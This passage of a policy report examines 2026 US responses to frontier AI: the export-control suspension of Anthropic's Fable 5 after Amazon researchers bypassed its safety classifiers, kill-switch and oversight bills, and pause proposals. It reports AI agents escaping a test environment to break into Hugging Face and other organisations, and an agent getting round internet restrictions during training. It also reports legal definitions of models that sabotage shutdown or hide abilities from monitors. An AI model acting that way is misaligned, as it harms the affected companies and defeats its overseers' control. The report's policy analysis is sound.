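Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with several layers of protection, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. According to two accounts from Anthropic's side, the government knew that the release was coming. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic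 said that the company had given notice several times and heard no objection. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved it.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called senior officials to say its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so the warning was hard to dismiss as a rival's attack. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (Washington Examiner, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met with Bessent and other officials, who decided to cut off access, and that Trump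 approved soon afterwards.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, a government caller gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat. Anthropic left them up. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., about a day after Amazon's call, users had lost access to Fable 5.

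The letter required a Commerce Department licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The requirement covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not describe the evidence for this risk.

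More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that Sunday asking the government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost daily.

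On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only, and only for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Reddie (2026) quotes his letter in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could vet every organisation on the list but not Fable 5's customers. The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, a date that Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) confirms, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

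### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions of export law. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

The other comes from the department's own regulations. It lets officials tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports, if there is an unacceptable risk that the items will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new regulation. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

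Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that even the Biden administration's rule on AI exports, which the Trump administration had abandoned, controlled only a model's weights. Weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as an export, because someone can copy them and carry them abroad. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling only those would not have affected ordinary users.

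Lutnick's order therefore depended on the claim that using a model over the internet counts as an export. When a customer in Toronto types a question and gets an answer, no software crosses the border. The department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

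The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the concept of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat a chat with Fable 5 as a release, since the user never sees the weights or the code. Commerce would probably reply that access gradually gives away the technology, because a rival can "distil" a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. But the regulations don't count giving a foreign national the compiled form of a program as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it.

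The order's geographical reach was also a problem, because the military-intelligence provision applies to particular countries and the letter covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that, although it accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the fear of foreign intelligence services a factual basis. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also called the order an unprecedented use of export control law.

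Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government's claim to this authority was at least plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's detailed help with a cyberattack might qualify. But that argument covers only dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards could not block those answers, and it and Anthropic disagreed about that.

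### How much did the bypass prove?

Both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous this was and how Anthropic had behaved.

According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein reports, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a bypass that made a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and "moved to fix or pause access".

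Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which revealed a few simple flaws that were already known. It objected that recalling commercial products on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases if the standard applied to every company, because no company can make a model completely resistant to bypasses. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

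The two accounts of Anthropic's conduct are partly compatible. The company left the models up after officials asked it to take them down, because it thought the finding did not justify a recall. Whether officials had given it a real chance to fix the problem depends on what they told it on Friday morning, which only the participants know.

Most outside opinion on the seriousness of the finding favoured Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had worked with publicly known flaws and flaws they had deliberately inserted into code, and had described no new vulnerabilities in real software. She thought officials had misread the paper.

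But the comparison with weaker models doesn't fully address the officials' worry. A simple piece of demonstration code is about the most Haiku 4.5 can produce. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A technique that gets Fable 5 to do an easy task might also get it to do a hard one. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

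Anthropic replied that it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety around the dangerous ones. In its view, the Amazon technique had got only requests within that margin past the classifiers, and no tester had yet found a "universal" bypass that opened up a whole class of harmful behaviour. Trying the technique on requests that only a Mythos-level model could fulfil could settle the matter. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision and asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On the public record, the government's case for a wider danger was an inference from what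 Mythos could do without safeguards.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. Still, the order was probably motivated by genuine fear rather than a wish to punish the company, because Bessent had been warning banks about Mythos since April and the alarm in June came from one of Anthropic's own investors. The dispute probably left officials unwilling to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt.

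### The terms of the lifting

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests that come up in routine programming, which then go to the older Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led the department to act.

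The repair was narrow too, since it dealt with one technique and Anthropic had said at the launch that others would probably turn up. An official who believed on 12 June that the safeguards could not contain the underlying model would have had little reason to change their mind because of the new classifier. It seems more likely that two weeks of joint review made the original report look less serious, or that Anthropic's promises about the future mattered more than the repair.

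Anthropic made four voluntary commitments. It would give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the government could test them before broad release. It would quickly report significant safeguard bypasses and patterns of misuse. It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and it would work with other companies towards a shared voluntary standard. These commitments partly extended testing arrangements that were nearly two years old.

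Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a bypass on how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort an attack then takes, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic is right about the weaker models, so the draft reflects Anthropic's side of the argument. Even so, any agreed scale would have given both sides a standard for judging the report on 12 June.

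Lutnick's letter of 30 June stated the bargain in more general terms. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), it recorded Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no criteria for doing so and promised no hearing or appeal. Early access remained optional for every developer under the executive order, but Anthropic now had a specific reason not to refuse it, since the department might reimpose the requirement.

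The law firm Spencer Fane had a side in the matter because it represented Legion LegalTech, an American startup that makes software for litigators and employs Canadian developers in Canada. Legion sued the government on 23 June and named Lutnick among the defendants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion said that its developers had instantly lost their main tool and that it could never recover the lost ground in such a fast-moving field. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments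 on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms, so *Legion LegalTech v. United States* ended without a ruling on whether the department had the power it had used.

### Strong evidence in April, strong action in June

The April evidence was much better than the June evidence. An independent institute had measured Mythos Preview's abilities, and software maintainers had patched flaws that the model found. The federal response took eight weeks and was voluntary. In June, a contested report about a handful of minor flaws led to the removal of two successful models from the market within a day.

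One reason is that in April Anthropic was already keeping Mythos Preview from the public, so officials who feared the model had little to withdraw and could turn to defending banks and government networks. By 12 June a version of the model was on sale to the public, and every hour of delay seemed to prolong the danger. But the June report would have alarmed hardly anyone without the April results. Officials reacted to a small flaw in the safeguards because they already believed the underlying model was very dangerous, and Anthropic had done more than anyone to persuade them of that.

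The evidence is also more likely to have caused this restriction than to have caused the state laws. Illinois legislators were considering audits before Mythos existed. No comparable plan for a licence requirement on Fable 5 has come to light, and the president had just signed a text disclaiming such a requirement. The order came within a day of Amazon's call. Hostility to Anthropic may have affected how harsh the order was, but that hostility was already months old and does not explain why the order came that Friday.

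Lutnick's order could come so quickly because it used an existing statute and needed the agreement of only the president and a few senior officials. SB 1047, by contrast, spent seven months in California's legislature before the governor vetoed it. Using existing law removed most of the fourth and fifth steps in the chain, which are drafting a proposal and getting it past the veto points. But when so few people decide, the outcome can depend heavily on who spoke to them last, and they can lift a restriction as easily as they impose it. In May, one phone call from Sacks had been enough to stop a far milder measure. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's stumbles on AI policy over the past two years illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's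 *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

The order restricted access to the models but not AI development. Anthropic could still train stronger models, and its American employees could still use the two that were no longer available to the public. The ban on use by its foreign employees came closest to slowing research, since frontier companies depend heavily on foreign researchers. Lutnick lifted that part first for Mythos 5.

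Amodei had asked for the government to have a similar power two days before the letter arrived. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he wanted mandatory testing by a qualified third party, government authority to block any model the tests showed to be unacceptably dangerous, and protection against political favouritism. The Commerce Department blocked the model without that process. The later Kill Switch bill in Congress cites the episode.

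On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release. Officials did not need to send a letter to get this result. The administration official who spoke to Axios expected any future model at Mythos's level or above to go through the administration first, and another person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

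## The agent break-ins of summer 2026 and the response in Washington

In June 2026 officials acted because people might misuse Fable 5. A month later AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked a real company without being told to. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could break into computer systems when the agents escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, OpenAI announced on 21 July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had caused the incident. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured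 tests since April, and disclosed a fourth case in September.

These events come closer to Birkland's idea of a focusing event than any evaluation does, although the known harm was to computer systems, not people.

Members of the House introduced two bills two days after OpenAI's announcement and announced a third in September. By early December Congress had enacted none of them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

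Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would make large developers keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. According to Anadolu Agency, the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would check afterwards that it had done so.

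The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a system only if the computation used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, the same figure as in SB 1047. The company must also be offering the system to outside users and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security would revise both definitions every year.

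The department could issue an order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
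- It escapes control more generally, by pursuing a goal that nobody intended it to have.

The order would have to be proportionate. Officials could have the company block particular accounts, cut off all users or shut the system down. Under the bill, the department would also consider milder steps, such as disabling one ability or switching customers to an earlier version. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. At $20 million a day, a company that barely met the revenue test would owe a year's revenue from the system after 25 days.

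*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to two events: the Hugging Face break-in and the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic. The bill probably would not have applied to either. It covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began inside a test, partly with a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The bill fits the Fable 5 case even less well. Amazon's researchers got past the model's safeguards in a kind of test, and nobody alleged that the model had acted on its own.

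The announcement also describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text allows an order only after an incident. A test showing that a model could take down a power grid would not be enough. The bill would give the government a firm legal basis for withdrawing a released model, but only in response to the model's past behavior.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. It would reach further into AI development than any law or bill described so far and would also remove much of what California, New York and Illinois had enacted.

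The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place more duties on larger developers. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks when releasing it. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check compliance. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would need a verification organisation that is licensed by the Commerce Department and can access their unredacted records at any time.

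Unlike the Illinois auditor, that organisation would judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The standard is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. On a simple reading, even a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass if its expected benefits exceeded $10 billion. The judgement would depend heavily on who makes the estimates, because the developer gets much of the benefit while the public bears most of the risk.

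If the verifier concluded that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgement and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by building a close copy.

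The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evading control. An "imminent" risk is "present or impending". On a broad reading, a model that could do such things presents the risk as soon as it exists, and a convincing evaluation might justify an order. But Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill and developed its system of licensed verifiers, evidently reads the power more narrowly. It asked for more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The courts would have to decide how much the word "imminent" limits the power.

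The FRONTIER Act handles the July break-in better than the Kill Switch Act does. It would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, with no exception for testing. But the break-in alone would probably not have justified a suspension unless officials expected the same agents to cause damage on the scale of $1 billion.

The bill would also limit the government by making its emergency power the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's June letter set no criteria for its own withdrawal and offered Anthropic no hearing, while an order under the bill would have to provide both. However, a future Secretary could cite the same reason Lutnick did, the danger of foreign military intelligence using the models, and argue that the "exclusive means" clause did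 not apply.

The override of state laws has drawn the most opposition. States could no longer impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the laws at issue. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze on state laws in an earlier draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Lieu, whose own bill does not override state laws, said he would reject federal standards that bar states from setting stricter ones.

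By December the sponsors were divided. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would displace only weaker state laws. It would also require disclosures and audits where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She had not released the text by 26 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

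### What the break-in changed in the bills

Both July bills were largely ready before anyone in Congress could have known about the break-in from public sources. The Kill Switch Act carries a printing stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft stamped 2 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says that draft already defined terms including catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents and independent verifiers.

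The sponsors made one change between June and July that looks like a response, cutting the deadline for reporting a safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a blog commentary on the bill, calls the change wise given the week's events. But SB 1047 had set the same 72-hour deadline two years earlier, so the sponsors may have chosen it for other reasons.

The break-in strengthened the case for the bill more than it changed the bill's text. Representative Erin Houchin, in the press release from Trahan's office, called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". A month later Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing AI systems and asked for a committee session in September to amend the bill and vote on it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September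 Obernolte was still hoping for a first hearing in November.

The Stop Rogue AI Act was the last of the three and is the mildest. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced it on 9 September and cited Hugging Face as their example. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, for guidance on how organisations should keep track of AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. It would not give anyone the power to stop a model. The sponsors had not formally introduced it by mid-September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. In November, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, listed it among the proposals awaiting the new Congress.

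Legislators who want to respond quickly can ask an agency for guidance, while drafting a power to suspend development takes months. That may explain why the latest of the three bills requires the least. The pattern doesn't always hold, however, since Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence six days earlier.

Kingdon's theory fits these events up to a point. Within two days the problem had become vivid and the proposals were ready, so the problem and policy streams were about as favourable as they can get, but the third stream, politics, did not align with them.

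### Pauses, an accord and an inquiry

The developers restricted themselves before any government did. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, on models it was preparing to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, another of its agents got round restrictions on internet access during training, and the company paused further training and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, before the separate delay that Amodei announced in November.

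These pauses are the clearest cases of evidence leading to a limit on development, the strictest of the five degrees. The companies paused after the incidents, cited them or the dangers they had revealed, and stopped the kind of training and testing in which agents had escaped. But each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and no outsider could have forced it to pause longer or forced a competitor to pause at all.

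On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It leaves room for later regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Illinois had already made yearly outside audits compulsory from 2028, which reduced what the accord added for the largest developers.

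A day later an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency for consumer protection and competition, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the disclosure could not have prompted it. An investigation may eventually lead to penalties or binding promises, but it does not restrict companies while it is under way.

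### Companies ask for a slower pace and Trump refuses

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk publicly agreed the same day. A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, which is largely why Anthropic had in February dropped its pledge to pause. A company can therefore call for a common pace and still consistently refuse to stop alone. It also risks little by making that call when agreement looks unlikely. The Associated Press notes that nobody knew how much oversight the companies would accept in practice.

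Trump dismissed the calls two days later. He asked on Truth Social when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them, and he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He regards the industry as vital to competition with other countries and to the American stock market. In these remarks he rejected the prediction that worse would follow, and perhaps also questioned the motives of the people making it, but he did not deny that the break-in happened. His administration had been just as hostile to regulation before the summer. In February the White House wrote to Republican leaders in Utah that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, and the bill died in the state senate.

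Republican leaders in Congress were less dismissive but in no hurry. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that AI legislation could not be rushed. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was revising a 2023 bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Ted Cruz. WLRN cites a Politico report in which unnamed sources said drafts would have made companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

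Democrats wanted a vote before the election. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo and 106 colleagues asked Johnson to cancel the autumn recess to hold one. Liccardo argued that Congress was repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm. Some harm had been documented by then, but the House took its recess anyway.

Test results played a small part in these exchanges. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours and favours strong regulation, thinks the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of Jacob Coxon did the most to build support in Congress. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. If Wiblin is right, Coxon's warning moved legislators about as much as a real attack did, though it revealed no new capability.

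### The November elections and the votes for a law

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. By 1 December, Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 House seats for the Democrats and 173 for the Republicans, and a Democratic Senate majority of 56 to 44. The new members take office in January, so Republicans still decide what comes to a vote in December.

Crowell & Moring reports that 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues see an apparent mandate to address AI in a similar result from an NBC exit poll. But the finding combines two issues that can be separate. It counts someone who voted against a data centre because it would raise electricity bills the same as someone who fears rogue agents, and it doesn't show which policy either of them wants. A voter can also name many major factors.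 Wiblin, who would have every reason to play up the result, puts AI no higher than fourth or fifth among the issues that drove the vote.

The public and Senate votes that month support the more cautious reading. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits and electricity prices that would protect households from the energy costs of data centres. That majority is large enough to override a veto, but the bill does not address what models can do.

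A bill on dangerous capabilities first has to get through committee. The Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees if its sponsors had filed it whole, so they split it up. In July the Science Committee approved the parts it received, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Kill Switch Act to the Homeland Security Committee, where it remained on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A single new committee for AI might speed up these bills, and senators have proposed versions of one. But several Democrats who expect to lead existing committees have lobbied against this because they would lose control over part of the subject.

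Lieu's prospects have improved. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November. He wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If it isn't, he will have to reintroduce it.

Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end a filibuster, the practice of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. If all 56 senators on the Democratic side vote together from January, they will need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get those votes, since Republicans such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have already pressed for action.

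The president's veto is a much higher barrier. Overriding it takes two thirds of each house, which is 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 of the 44 Republican senators (a quarter) and about 31 of the 173 Republican representatives (almost a fifth). Those Republicans would be voting against their own president on an issue where he has taken a strong position. They might do so for a bill that requires companies to report incidents, but at present they seem unlikely to do so for one that lets officials suspend training.

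Congress can avoid a direct confrontation with the president by attaching AI provisions to a bill he would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill, which this year includes a pay raise for the armed forces. Trump did veto the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within days. The possibility of another override is part of the reason to use this bill, because many legislators who would not defy him over AI would do so over military pay.

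The AI measure with the best chance of getting into this year's bill is a tighter limit on chip sales to China, which both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support adding. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that, as of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips, while the House had passed its version of the bill without comparable provisions. The restriction already had votes in both parties, and it would fall on a foreign rival and not on American developers.

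The new majority will also be able to summon company staff to testify under oath, which doesn't require Trump's signature. Wiblin wants Congress to ask which models the companies are training and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety test results. Such hearings would produce more evidence, but he doubts that anything short of another shock as great as the Hugging Face break-in would change Trump's mind or create a majority large enough to overrule him.

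## Proposals to pause or ban the most advanced AI

The Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts would let officials stop a particular model once it had done something dangerous or seemed about to. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause all of the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would permanently ban building AI that surpasses human abilities. Both the pause and the ban belong at the fifth step of the scale, limits on training or development.

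The sponsors cite the break-ins of summer 2026, but the demand for a halt was by then more than three years old.

### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

In late March 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs did not agree quickly. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and many thousands signed later.

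The labs were supposed to spend the six months agreeing on safety protocols that outside experts would audit, but the letter was vague about what would happen if they didn't finish. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, predicted that as the end approached, people would argue over whether to extend the pause, lift it or change its rules. In the meantime, companies would struggle to plan their hiring or research.

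The signatories cited research on the risks of AI and the labs' own acknowledgement of those risks. They did not cite any test in which a model had done something dangerous. No major lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

The same institute's short *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories include Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The statement does not specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met.

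This proposal would at first stop much less than the 2023 pause, since companies could keep training better models that fell short of superintelligence. But it could last far longer. The case for it again rested on forecasts. The companies said they aimed to build superintelligence within about a decade, and the signatories feared consequences ranging from mass unemployment to extinction. The signatories did not cite test results, although some were available by then, including those that Newsom's panel had collected four months earlier.

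### Sanders moves from buildings to abilities

Sanders first tried to slow AI by proposing, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, to ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. GovInfo, the federal document repository, lists the Senate bill as S. 4214, introduced on 25 March 2026. The bill's findings, in *AI Data Center Moratorium* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quote the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. They also cover economic fears, such as Jeff Bezos's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 Amazon warehouse workers with robots.

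Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two weeks after that date, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in almost four months after that date, so neither event can explain why Sanders wanted a halt. They may explain why he moved from restricting buildings to restricting what models can do.

He and Casar announced the bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relies mainly on demonstrated capabilities. It recounts the Hugging Face break-in and quotes messages between the agents, such as "We should obey collective". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the sponsors also cited break-ins by Anthropic's models and one by a Meta model, which hacked another company after a badly configured test gave it internet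 access.

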